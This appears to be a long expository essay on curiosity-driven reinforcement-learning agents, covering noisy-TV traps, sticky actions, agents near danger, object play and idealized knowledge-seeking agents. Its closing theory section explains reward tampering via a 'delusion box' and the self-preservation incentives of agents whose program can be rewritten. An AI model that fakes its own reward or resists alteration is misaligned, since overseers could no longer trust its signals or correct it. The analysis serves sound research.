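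Each result averages only three runs, but the effect is large, and the sticky and non-sticky runs differ only in the controls. The comparison also settles a question the 2018 experiment left open, because some of these agents were driven by curiosity alone. Jarrett and colleagues report rooms and scores but don't describe what the stuck agents were doing. Their results therefore confirm that sticky actions can stop a prediction-error agent from exploring, but not that the agent stops at a doorway.

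Sticky actions don't stop every curious agent. RND still worked with them, as did the agents in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, which receive a bonus based on visit counts and averaged 11,618 points with the same settings. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) rewards agents for unfamiliar pairings of sound and image, and found similar trends across its Atari games with and without sticky actions. Agents get trapped only when their controls are random and they are rewarded for failing to predict the results.

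### Accounting for luck after the fact

Jarrett and colleagues explain their remedy with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on a six and loses. The player couldn't have predicted the loss, but it is obvious once they know the die showed a number from one to five. A player who understands the game has nothing to learn from betting again.

Their agent's model works the same way. After each step, one network looks at what happened and produces a summary z of whatever could not have been predicted. A second network, f, then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the earlier observation, the action and z. The reward is what it still gets wrong, plus a second term:

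r = (1/λ) ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ, z)‖² + log [p(z | xₜ, aₜ) / p(z)]

At the doorway, z only has to record whether the game repeated the last move. A model that has learned both rooms can then reconstruct the next frame, and the reward disappears. If the next room is new, this information doesn't help the model reconstruct it, so the agent still gets a reward for going there.

The second term discourages z from copying the next frame, which would make every reconstruction perfect, so nothing would ever count as new. The term grows when z contains information that the observation and action already provide. Training the networks to keep it small pushes z to hold only the part of the outcome that is due to chance.

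With this change, the agent, now called BYOL-Hindsight, explored most of the rooms under sticky actions, whether or not it received the game score. It also did well in a small maze where choosing to do nothing covered the view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore endlessly chose to do nothing there, and RND also did badly.

The evidence from other games is weaker. BYOL-Hindsight beat BYOL-Explore in most of ten hard Atari games, but with only one run per game. Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration in Bank Heist by score, although Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that a car stuck in that game's trap could score more while covering less of the maze.

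### Dancing with skulls

The RND agent had no incentive to stay at the doorway. Burda and colleagues noticed that once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. They call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in Pitfall!, a jungle game.

This observation comes from watching the agent play. The paper does not report how often the agent did it or how often it died, and does not compare it with an agent that had no bonus. The researchers did use a number to judge when the agent had run out of points to collect. The agent estimates its future score separately from its future intrinsic reward, and they used the score estimate.

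"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that the agent's repeated interaction with dangerous objects "might be related" to how hard dangerous states are to reach. The character must time its jump correctly to be in midair above a skull, and an unskilled agent dies before it produces many such frames. RND's network has therefore trained on few of them, so its prediction error on them is high.

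Rarity plausibly explains why the agent starts jumping over skulls, but it explains less well why the agent continues. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), a serious drawback of RND is that the reward disappears as the network adapts, and an agent that jumps over the same skull in game after game gives the network the examples it lacked. If rarity were the only cause, the jumping should eventually stop. It could still last a long time, because those frames may remain a small share of all the frames the network trains on, and because rescaling amplifies whatever small errors are left. A plot of the bonus for skull jumps over the course of training would help, but the RND paper plots the bonus for only one episode.

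Visual variety could also explain why the agent keeps interacting with dangerous objects. The skull, gates and bridges are dangerous, but they also move or change. A character with 50 places to stand on an empty ledge can produce 50 different pictures. If a skull on the same ledge can be in 40 places, there are up to 2,000 pictures, and the network needs far longer to learn them. Researchers could test this explanation by making the skull harmless without changing how it looks or moves. If the agent kept jumping over it, variety would be a better explanation than danger.

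Forgetting is a third possible explanation. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes how an agent that learns to avoid catastrophes stops collecting training data about them. Its network then forgets that they are bad, and the agent returns to them. The paper's remedy is a separate model that keeps a permanent store of dangerous states. In an RND agent, the network that produces the novelty bonus may also get worse at frames it hasn't seen lately, which would make the skull look new again. But an agent that kept forgetting would alternate between caution and recklessness, and a settled pattern doesn't look much like that.

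None of these explains why the agent waited until it had run out of points. Probably it waited because dying earlier would have meant losing the points it could still collect. Suppose a jump brings a bonus of 0.2 and has a 10% chance of ending the game. With points worth 5 still to collect, the agent loses 0.5 on average by jumping, which is more than the bonus. With no points left, it has nothing to lose, so the jump is worth making. On this account, the skull was always mildly rewarding, and only the expected loss from dying changed. I expect this change and variety together to explain most of what the researchers saw, with rarity mattering mainly at the start, but nobody has run the experiment with the harmless skull.

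### A bonus for losing a life

Burda and colleagues plot the agent's RND bonus over a single episode, the first in which it picked up a torch, after passing through 17 rooms. They matched many of the spikes to events in the game. Four came when the agent lost a life, eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy, three when it got past a difficult obstacle, and the largest when it took the torch.

A reward for losing a life seems to contradict the finding that curious agents avoid death. The formula from Breakout can accommodate both if it includes the surprise of dying, s:

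cost of dying = (a − b) × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − s

Losing one life doesn't restart the game, so the way back might take only 20 steps. If the agent gets 1 unit of reward per step at the frontier and 0.1 on the way back, with γ = 0.99, dying there loses it about 16.4 units of discounted reward, far more than a spike of 3 would add. But if the agent is somewhere dull, where it gets only 0.1 per step anyway, it loses nothing on the way back and gains 3 by dying.

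An agent with nothing left to find may gain more from narrowly avoiding the skull than from walking into it. Near misses also produced spikes, twice as many as deaths did in that episode, and an agent that survives can try again at once without using up a life. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar frames near danger would therefore be expected to jump over the skull, whether or not it gets anything for death itself. This remains a guess, since there is only one episode and no record of deaths.

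### Counting deaths in a grid of lava and ice

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, counted deaths. Their agents received no task reward and explored a small grid where lava was fatal and ice made movement random. They compared rewards for rarely visited states, for information gain and for empowerment. Each agent had 10,000 steps, repeated over five rounds.

The information-gain agent discovered the most states but often died. It kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions of where it would slide, and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent never died, because it never left its starting state. An agent given the sum of the two rewards made more discoveries per death, because it explored most of the grid but left uncontrollable places once it recognized them.

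The agent couldn't predict the ice, and the lava happened to be next to it, so these deaths don't show an attraction to danger. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge could likewise die often near skulls while being rewarded only for the skulls' movement.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an agent that learned its own description of the grid from images. The novelty-seeking agent now sometimes went back and forth between a few states, much as the dynamics agent did at its doorway, but for a different reason. Its description of familiar places kept shifting slightly as it learned, so those places kept counting as new.

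### Novelty as a reason for caution

Work on safe exploration mostly adds a safeguard to the novelty reward. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent first explores for a fixed number of episodes with no task reward, only a reward for visiting places where its model is uncertain. It may choose only policies it has reason to think are safe. A policy is allowed if its predicted penalty for unsafe behavior stays below a limit under every model of the world that fits the agent's data. The agent has to start with at least one policy known to be safe, and more become available as it learns.

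An agent like this would have to learn how a skull moves before being allowed to jump over it. In their paper, As and colleagues prove that the idealized method stays safe with high probability, under assumptions about how smoothly the world behaves. Their practical version broke safety limits significantly less often than other methods on standard benchmarks.

Three studies from 2026 put the signal to other uses. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates prediction error much as a curious agent does, but uses it to set the threshold at which a safety system intervenes:

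τ = τₘₐₓ − ρ(C)(τₘₐₓ − τₘᵢₙ)

Here C is the prediction error and ρ rescales it. If the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.8, it is 0.8 on a road the model predicts well and falls towards 0.2 on one it predicts badly, so the system intervenes sooner. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) goes further and gives the agent a negative reward for novelty, along with a mentor who knows a safe action but needn't recognize every catastrophe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an intrinsic term to the agent's estimate of safety costs, which would otherwise be too low, and reports significantly fewer violations during learning.

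An agent penalized for novelty has reason to back away from an unfamiliar frame above a skull, but also from the door to a room it has never seen. This approach therefore suits an agent that already has a task better than one whose only purpose is to explore. ActSafe keeps the reward for exploring, but someone has to define in advance what counts as unsafe. The RND bonus includes no such definition, and it treats a narrow escape and a new room alike, as novel events.

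## A playroom, a robot arm and a humanoid: seeking objects that are hard to predict

In Montezuma's Revenge, the objects that attracted curious agents were also dangerous, worth points or on the way to another room. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a simpler setting, a bare simulated room with one or two blue shapes and no score, exits or hazards. The agent ended up spending most of its time with the shapes.

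The room measured 10 by 10 meters. The agent was a sphere with a camera, and it could roll forward or backward and turn. In what the researchers call a play state, when an object was in view and no more than two meters away, the agent could also push and twist the object. The researchers drew the objects from a set of 16 cones, cylinders, blocks, pyramids and balls, and randomly repositioned everything every 8,000 to 33,000 steps.

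The world model in this experiment looks backward. It sees what the camera recorded before and after an action and guesses what the action was. ICM uses the same exercise to learn its features, but here the agent seeks out situations where the guess itself is wrong. A second network, the self-model, takes the current view and a proposed action and predicts how large the world model's errors will be over the next T steps. At each step the agent draws 1,000 random actions and picks one of them with probability

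π(a) ∝ exp(β[L₁(a) + L₂(a) + … + L_T(a)])

where Lᵢ(a) is the predicted error i steps ahead and β sets how strongly the agent favors large errors. There is no discount factor, so an error 40 steps away counts as much as an immediate one, and errors beyond step T don't count at all.

### Error falls, then rises

At first the agent moves at random and rarely gets within reach of an object. Almost all its experience is of its own motion, so the world model learns how the view changes when the agent rolls or turns, and its error falls. Meanwhile, the self-model learns to predict larger errors near objects. The agent then starts approaching objects, and the average error rises again.

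The model's error rose because its examples were getting harder, not because it was getting worse. When Haber and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of examples without objects in reach, it identified forward motion correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for a model trained on random movement. For the forces applied to objects, it scored 51.1%, compared with 42.1% for the other model.

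The simulator recorded how often an object was in play:

| Agent | Share of frames with an object in play |
|---|---|
| Curious, guesses the action | 61.1% |
| Curious, guesses the action with frozen random vision layers | 47.9% |
| Curious, predicts the next features, as ICM does | 12.8% |
| Random movement, frozen random vision layers | 0.5% |
| Random movement, learned vision layers | 0.4% |

A companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), reports 59.0% for the curious agent and 0.2% and 0.4% for the random ones. These percentages come from counts, and the curious agent's is more than a hundred times either of the others. Each figure pools 16 copies of the room that trained a single network, so it describes one agent's training rather than 16 independent agents. The same stages appeared about four times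 as fast when the researchers halved the room's width and length and the agent's speed.

### Why objects outlast self-motion

Two numbers describe the agent's own motion, its forward speed and its turning speed. It practices both at every step, and they have much the same effect everywhere in the room. Acting on an object adds six more numbers, for force and torque in three dimensions, and the result depends on the object's shape, how it is lying and what it hits. The model also has few early examples of object interaction to learn from, because random movement produces one in only about one frame in 250. By the time the model can easily predict self-motion, it has barely begun to learn about objects.

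No amount of training would remove all of the remaining error. Haber and colleagues give the example of an agent pressing an object straight into the floor. The object stays still however hard the agent presses, so the world model can't infer the force from the camera images. An agent that seeks out the model's errors therefore has an incentive to keep pressing. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

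A pressed object is easy for the agent that predicts the next features, because nothing moves. That agent spent much less time with objects, which suggests that unanswerable questions account for part of the 61%. But the two agents also used different settings, which may explain some of the difference, and the researchers write that it was unclear whether predicting features fully solved the problem.

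An agent can also be drawn to objects without learning much from them. The agent with frozen vision layers had an object in play in nearly half of all frames, yet its world model correctly identified even plain forward motion only 56% of the time. As with the laser gadget, an agent can stay interested indefinitely when its model is too limited to predict its world.

One design choice made objects more attractive. The self-model predicts only whether the error will exceed a cutoff, not how large it will be. The researchers "tuned" this cutoff, which was 0.28 in the main one-object experiment, "for object attention". They set it above almost all errors on self-motion and below almost all errors on objects, so in effect self-motion scored 0 and playing with an object scored 1. They had measured these errors early in the training of a randomly moving agent.

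The agent still had to find objects, turn towards them and keep them in view, and nobody told it what an object was. But the experiment doesn't show that an agent seeking the largest errors, without a cutoff, would also spend 61% of its time with objects.

### Gathering two objects

With two objects in the room, some agents went through a third stage. After learning to play with one object, they brought both within reach, and the world model's error rose again. The average distance between the agent and the objects fell to about two meters, the limit of the agent's reach. The self-model had three cutoffs in this experiment, so it could distinguish bad predictions from very bad ones.

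An agent that summed errors over 40 steps gathered both objects, while agents with horizons of 5 or 20 steps played with one at a time. The horizon matters because the gain from a second object must make up for the time spent fetching it. Suppose playing with one object yields 1 unit of error per step, playing with two yields 1.5, and fetching the second takes 10 steps that yield nothing. Over 20 steps, staying with one object yields 20 units and fetching the other yields 15. Over 40 steps, the totals are 40 and 45. With these numbers, fetching the second object yields more only if the agent looks more than 30 steps ahead.

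A long horizon wasn't sufficient, because the agent that predicted features never reached this stage even with one.

The world model seems to have learned something about shapes from the extra difficulty. Haber and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features to identify which of the 16 shapes was in view. It was right 12.3% of the time for random movement with one object, 28.5% for curiosity with one object and 39.7% for curiosity with two.

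Interest in objects may not last either. In the smaller room, the world model's error eventually dipped again. The researchers suspect the same would have happened in the full-sized room, but they didn't have the computing power to train long enough to find out.

### A robot arm with two cubes

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained curiosity-only agents for 100,000 episodes on two simulated robots. One was an arm with a three-fingered gripper, facing a red and a blue cube in a bin with sloping walls. Its episodes lasted 20 seconds, for a total of about 23 days of simulated time. The other was a small humanoid with 20 joints, whose episodes lasted up to 10 seconds.

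The reward was the usual squared prediction error, here for the robot's next state s, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

r = tanh(η‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²)

The robots' behavior changed throughout training:

| Episodes (approximate) | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First few thousand | Pushes both cubes around | Learns to balance, by 2,000 |
| 15,000 | Starts to prefer the red cube and lifts it for sustained periods | Stumbles forward and backward in small steps |
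| 25,000 to 30,000 | Lifts reliably without using the slopes | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes out of the workspace | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling backward, and sits down |
| 55,000 | | Walks again, with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, with knee bends and stretches |
| 80,000 | Starts moving both cubes at once | |

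Each column describes a single run. Groth and colleagues write that diverse behaviors emerged consistently, but they don't report when or in what order they emerged in other runs, so these times don't show when curious robots typically acquire skills.

Some of the timeline comes from measurements, and the rest from watching the robots. The researchers saved the policy every 100 episodes and tested each saved copy 20 times on reaching and lifting each cube or, for the humanoid, on walking forward and backward. Groth and colleagues write that the arm "investigates" the stability of the cubes in a targeted way. The reward formula explains this behavior more simply, because it favors outcomes that are hard to predict, and tiny differences in the push decide which way a cube on its edge will fall.

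The arm began to prefer the red cube around the time it first managed sustained lifting. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting added a new source of prediction error, the cube's height, and so made the arm return to that cube. This would explain why the arm stayed with whichever cube it lifted first, but not why that cube was red. The cubes were the same size and the reward did not depend on color, so the arm might well have settled on the blue one in another run.

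### What kept the humanoid upright

The humanoid's episode ended early if its hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. Of the two reasons for avoiding death described for Breakout, the survival bonus fits better here, because the reward is never negative and the agent stops collecting it when it falls. Groth and colleagues give the same explanation.

The robot always restarted in the same familiar standing position, which could have had a similar effect. But this would require the learning algorithm to count rewards from the next episode, and nothing in the paper suggests that it did.

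The 15-degree rule also shaped the robot's later behavior. A robot that must keep its hips upright can sit but can't thrash around on the floor. By contrast, the novelty-seeking humanoid that Berseth and colleagues trained learned to jump off a cliff. The lifelike balancing and stepping therefore resulted partly from the designers' choice of when to end an episode.

*Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) shows another way that curiosity can favor keeping control. A robot had to push a ball up a tilted table to a reward near the top. If it dropped the ball, the episode continued, but the robot couldn't get the ball back and had nothing to explore until the next reset. It therefore had to learn to balance the ball from curiosity alone before it could discover the reward. The researchers ran this on a physical robot as well as in simulation, with about 21 hours of training for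 each experiment of 150,000 steps.

### Why behaviors appear and then vanish

The arm's reward for lifting a cube shrinks as the world model learns to predict how lifted cubes move. Suppose lifting initially gives a reward of 0.5 per step, which halves every 5,000 episodes, while carrying a cube sideways gives a constant 0.2. After about 6,600 episodes, carrying gives the larger reward, and training shifts the policy towards it.

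The old behavior then disappears because one network controls everything the arm does. Training it to carry changes the same weights that made it lift, and the agent gets no reward for keeping a skill. The agent also discards its oldest reward records first, so the examples in which lifting earned a high reward eventually drop out of its training data. Researchers call this loss of a learned skill catastrophic forgetting.

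However, a falling test score can exaggerate the loss. The arm lifted cubes steadily between about 20,000 and 35,000 episodes, and later carried them over long distances at a lower height. A policy that carries cubes will do worse on a lifting test, even though it still has to grasp and lift them.

Behaviors can also return, as the humanoid's balancing did after about 70,000 episodes. The knee bends and stretches were new, so they could produce more prediction errors. The world model may also have become less accurate about balancing in the meantime, because it replaced old experience at random once its memory was full. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

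*Temporal Representations for Exploration* gives a theoretical reason to expect an agent with a different reward to keep changing what it does. Its method, C-TeC, rewards states from which the future is hard to predict. In a simplified version of the problem, the researchers found no stable point that an agent could easily reach, so the mix of states it visits keeps shifting. C-TeC's reward also doesn't shrink to zero in the long run, whereas the researchers expect the rewards of RND and ICM to do so.

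As a remedy, Groth and colleagues save copies of the policy during training and reuse them. They trained a new agent to lift the red cube and let it use five saved policies as skills. Averaged over five runs, policies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as a hand-designed set of extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

This was a favorable test, because the curious arm had already been lifting the red cube during much of that period. Some of the saved policies could do all or most of the task before the new agent started learning. A task the arm had never performed, such as stacking the cubes, would test whether its play was useful more widely. Saving a policy every 100 episodes also produces 1,000 of them, and Groth and colleagues describe picking out the useful ones as an open problem.

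### Spinning and stretching

Groth and colleagues write that their arm didn't degenerate into "extreme behaviours like spinning motions", which they say appeared in earlier work. They cite *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Plan2Explore. This agent uses its world model to plan ahead, and its reward is the disagreement among five small networks that predict what it will see next.

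The paper itself only weakly supports the remark, because Sekar and colleagues discuss flips as tasks they set after exploration ended. They also published videos, which Groth and colleagues may have had in mind.

Plan2Explore probably tumbled while exploring, though the evidence is indirect and nobody reports how much. After exploring without a task, it could learn to make a simulated running robot flip in both directions using only its world model, with no further practice. An agent that had practiced only running did about as badly at flipping as one that had explored at random. A world model that can plan a flip was probably trained on a lot of rotation.

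*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Plan2Explore and an RND agent each controlled a simulated arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. The researchers watched the agents and saw that Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, while the RND agent mostly moved it around the center of the view and hit the buttons there. They also counted contacts with objects over a million steps, averaged over three runs, and both agents interacted with most objects less than the researchers' own method did.

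The agent seems to stretch the arm because this produces a lot of variety with very little skill. Noise is unlikely to be the cause, because the five networks should come to agree about anything random. An arm with six joints, each in one of ten positions, has a million different poses, and it can reach most of them without touching anything. A drawer moves only if the gripper meets the handle and pulls in the right direction. Until that happens by accident, the agent has no experience from which to learn that the drawer is worth exploring. Sancaktar and colleagues call this a "chicken-or-egg problem".

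Groth and colleagues' arm most likely went straight for the cubes because of how its world model described the scene. Instead of camera images, the model used 72 numbers, with 24 for the arm and 24 for each cube. Knocking a cube changes its position, orientation and speed at once, so a single touch can make a large part of the prediction wrong. In a camera image, by contrast, a small block takes up far fewer pixels than a moving arm.

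*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) provides some support for this. The agent's world model explicitly represents objects and the relations between them. The agent began interacting with objects early and did more complex things with them over time.

Haber and colleagues' agent turned to objects even though it saw only camera images, but it had no limbs to wave. It could only roll and turn, and it soon learned to predict that motion. The cutoff then removed most of the motion's remaining appeal. Whether a curious robot plays with objects or with its own body therefore seems to depend on how varied its body's movements are and how its model describes the scene. Giving the same arm both kinds of world model would test this directly.

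Sancaktar and colleagues address this by adding a reward for scenes that humans would be likely to find interesting. They showed GPT-4 pairs of images, asked which was more interesting, and trained a reward function on its answers. Their agent, SENSEI, seeks scenes that score highly and then explores from there, looking for situations it is uncertain about. It needed both parts in MiniHack, a dungeon game. An agent rewarded only for interesting scenes would carry a key to a chest and stay beside it without opening it. Opening the chest ended the episode and stopped the reward, so the survival bonus worked against exploration here.

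### Unrewarded behavior in newer experiments

In a newer experiment than the arm's, a simulated humanoid trained on the C-TeC reward escaped from a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall. None of the other methods that the researchers compared, including RND and ICM, discovered this. The researchers measured how much of the maze each agent covered over five runs, but they showed the jump in pictures and videos without reporting how often it happened.

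Agents can develop organized behavior without a task or a reward for novelty. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for empowerment, or control. Characteristic forms of group organization emerged both in a pair of agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock. Any claim that structured behavior is evidence of a drive for novelty therefore needs a comparison with other rewards.

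Curiosity can also speed up learning when an agent has a task. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained a simulated robot to follow commands made of a verb, a color and an object. It received rewards for following commands and for curiosity. The robot practiced 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers tested it on the other 120. With curiosity, it succeeded 85.1% of the time after 60,000 rounds of training, compared with 41% without. After 120,000 rounds, the robot without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster.

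Agents with no reward showed the widest range of behavior. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left 13 agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. They stacked blocks, climbed hills, laid out pictures on the ground, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and sometimes did nothing.

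Unlike the curious robots, these agents had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and their instructions described them as curious and easily bored (five further runs left that description out). Their activities therefore can't show what a prediction-error reward produces.

The language model's weights never changed, and the agents kept what they learned in text files. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of a technique for making extra blocks from one agent's notes, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. Its performance on three other tasks didn't change.

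Written notes can also preserve mistakes. Another agent had recorded that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. The note was false, and the agent built significantly taller towers once the researchers erased it. The bad habit had lasted because nothing overwrote it, unlike the useful skills that Groth and colleagues' arm lost to new training.

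## Ideal knowledge-seeking agents: what the theory predicts

Some of the habits in these experiments seem to come from weak learning. The curious agents in scanned homes kept spinning because their models did not retain what was behind them, and the agent with the laser gadget probably couldn't learn the physics of its own shots. A perfect learner would have neither problem. Theorists have described such learners and tested small versions in grid worlds. Their results help show which habits better learning would fix and which come from the reward itself.

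### Agents that act only to learn

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher or outside reward and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete account of how the world responds to any sequence of actions. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), the probability the agent assigns it. In the most general version, the list contains every world that a computer program could simulate, and worlds with shorter programs start with more weight.

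The agent predicts the next observation e by averaging over its hypotheses:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

Here ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to e, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. After observing e, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). This permanently rules out any hypothesis that assigned e zero probability. To choose an action, the agent considers every possible sequence of actions and observations up to its horizon, a set number of steps ahead, and works out how each sequence would change its weights.

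There are two main kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent gets the surprisal of what it observes, −log₂ ξ(e). On average this is the entropy of its predictions:

expected surprise = −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

An information-seeking agent gets the drop in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

information = H(w before) − H(w after), where H(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

The information an agent can expect from an action equals the expected surprise minus the noise, which is the surprise that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. If every hypothesis predicts each observation with certainty, there is no noise, and the two agents agree on the value of every action.

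The entropy-seeker is thus the ideal form of an agent rewarded for prediction error, and learning progress is a practical substitute for the information-seeker's reward.

### One coin, two values

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and each hypothesis has a weight of ½. The agent expects heads with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.81 bits. A toss has an entropy of 1 bit if the coin is known to be fair and 0 bits if it is known to have two heads, so the average noise is 0.5 bits. The first toss is therefore worth 0.81 bits to the entropy-seeker and 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits to the information-seeker.

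If the coin lands on tails, both agents know that it is fair. Every later toss is then worth 1 bit to the entropy-seeker, which is more than the first toss was worth, so the coin has become more attractive to it even though there is nothing left to learn about the coin. The information-seeker gets nothing from further tosses, because it has already removed the 1 bit of uncertainty it began with.

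*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that noise distracts an entropy-seeking agent from telling its hypotheses apart. Even a perfect learner of this kind would therefore still be attracted to the television in the maze. With ten channels, each press would give it about 3.3 bits of entropy.

The laser gadget would also lose its appeal for both agents if its effects aren't random, and neither agent would spin on the spot to see a view it had forgotten. With sticky actions, an entropy-seeker would still seek out the randomness in its own controls, but it would have no special reason to do so at doorways.

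An agent doesn't have to be a poor learner to avoid a boring restart, so both agents should avoid one while they have something better ahead. The information-seeker would have no reason to avoid a restart once it had learned the whole game.

### The delusion box

A perfect learner would also discover any way of tampering with its own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box runs a program that turns the world's real observation into the one the agent receives, and the agent can rewrite this program at each step. Until the agent does so, the box passes observations through unchanged.

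A reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of its observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so once its estimated probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. For an agent that expects 0.5 per step, the threshold is two-thirds. Exploring can raise the estimate close to 1, so the threshold does little to prevent the agent from using the box this way.

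A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. It will make some errors in the real world, and many if that world is complicated, but it will make none while watching a box that always shows the same picture. It therefore ends up unable to see the world, whereas a reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations unchanged.

The knowledge-seeking agent in this argument is entropy-seeking. It tries to make its history of observations as improbable as possible given its initial beliefs, so that it rules out as many hypotheses as it can. Fake observations don't help, because the agent wrote the program that produces them and knows what they will be. At most they confirm that the world contains a box. Real observations can also rule out rival accounts of everything beyond the box, so Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't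 use the box consistently. It might still use it occasionally.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) points out that these arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau themselves mostly call them statements and arguments. Their argument about knowledge-seeking covers only an agent that already knows how the world will respond. They expect that an agent still learning this would behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

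The argument also depends on the box being unable to produce randomness. If it could, an entropy-seeker could program it to show static. Static has the highest entropy an observation can have, so no real scene would be worth more to the agent. An information-seeker would have no incentive to do this.

Hibbard objects on more practical grounds that knowledge-seekers have very specialised goals, so their resistance to the box doesn't help a designer who wants an agent to do something other than learn. He proposes instead to reward an agent for the state of the world according to its learned model, rather than for what it observes.

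*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes a small demonstration of the argument as it applies to reward-seekers. A reward-seeking agent was placed in a maze with a tile that replaced every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶. The agent searched the maze normally until the tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to it and ignored everything else. The thesis does not show a knowledge-seeking agent facing the same tile.

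### Survival as a means of learning

Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. This is a more serious threat than losing a game, which leaves the agent's networks unchanged. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets 1 for every step that its program is intact.

A reward-seeker with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it can keep programming the box. Only a change to the agent's own code can stop it. In the special case that Ring and Orseau analyse, its best policy is therefore the same as the survival agent's.

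A knowledge-seeker also needs to keep its program intact, since an altered agent might no longer choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau write that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". But they argue that its goal doesn't reduce to survival, because an agent can stay intact and learn nothing. A survival agent, by contrast, will stop exploring in some worlds. If it has good evidence that a button briefly erases its program, it will never press that button again, so it won't find out if the button has become harmless.

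On this account, the value of survival to the agent equals what it still expects to gain. An entropy-seeker with a horizon of 100 steps, watching one fair coin flip per step, would lose 100 bits by dying. An information-seeker that knew everything about its world would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to protect itself. In the general theory, though, the agent always has a little left to learn, because some hypotheses can't be tested yet. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no evidence gathered before then can rule out.

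Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, show that the information-seeker avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape. This fits its goal of gaining information if a trap leaves it little to learn.

A technical choice can also affect how an ideal agent treats the risk of the world ending. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an entropy-seeker that looks one step ahead and has two actions. The first has a 10% chance of giving an observation, which reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. The second has a 50% chance of giving an observation, but that observation is the same in both worlds. If no observation comes, the world has ended.

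The entropy formula gives 0.43 bits for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the agent picks the second, from which it can learn nothing. Leike and Hutter fix this by rescaling the probabilities of the observations so that they add up to 1. The first action is then worth 1 bit and the second 0. But rescaling amounts to assuming that the world will go on, so the agent now picks the first action and ignores its 90% chance of ending everything.

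### Knowledge-seekers in a small maze

AIXIjs is software that runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser. It is named after AIXI, an ideal reward-seeking agent. Aslanides describes the software in the 2016 thesis, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents the main experiments more briefly.

The agents explored a maze on a 10 × 10 grid of tiles. They could sense whether each neighbouring tile was a wall, and whether they had just received a reward. One tile, the dispenser, gave a reward at random 75% of the time. The agents planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures before each move.

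The experiments included an information-seeker and two entropy-seekers. One entropy-seeker used surprisal as its reward and the other used −ξ(e), the negative of the probability it had assigned to what it observed. The second reward averages −0.1 per press for a television with ten channels and is −1 for an outcome the agent is sure of, so it is higher for the television than for the familiar corridor, as squared prediction error is.

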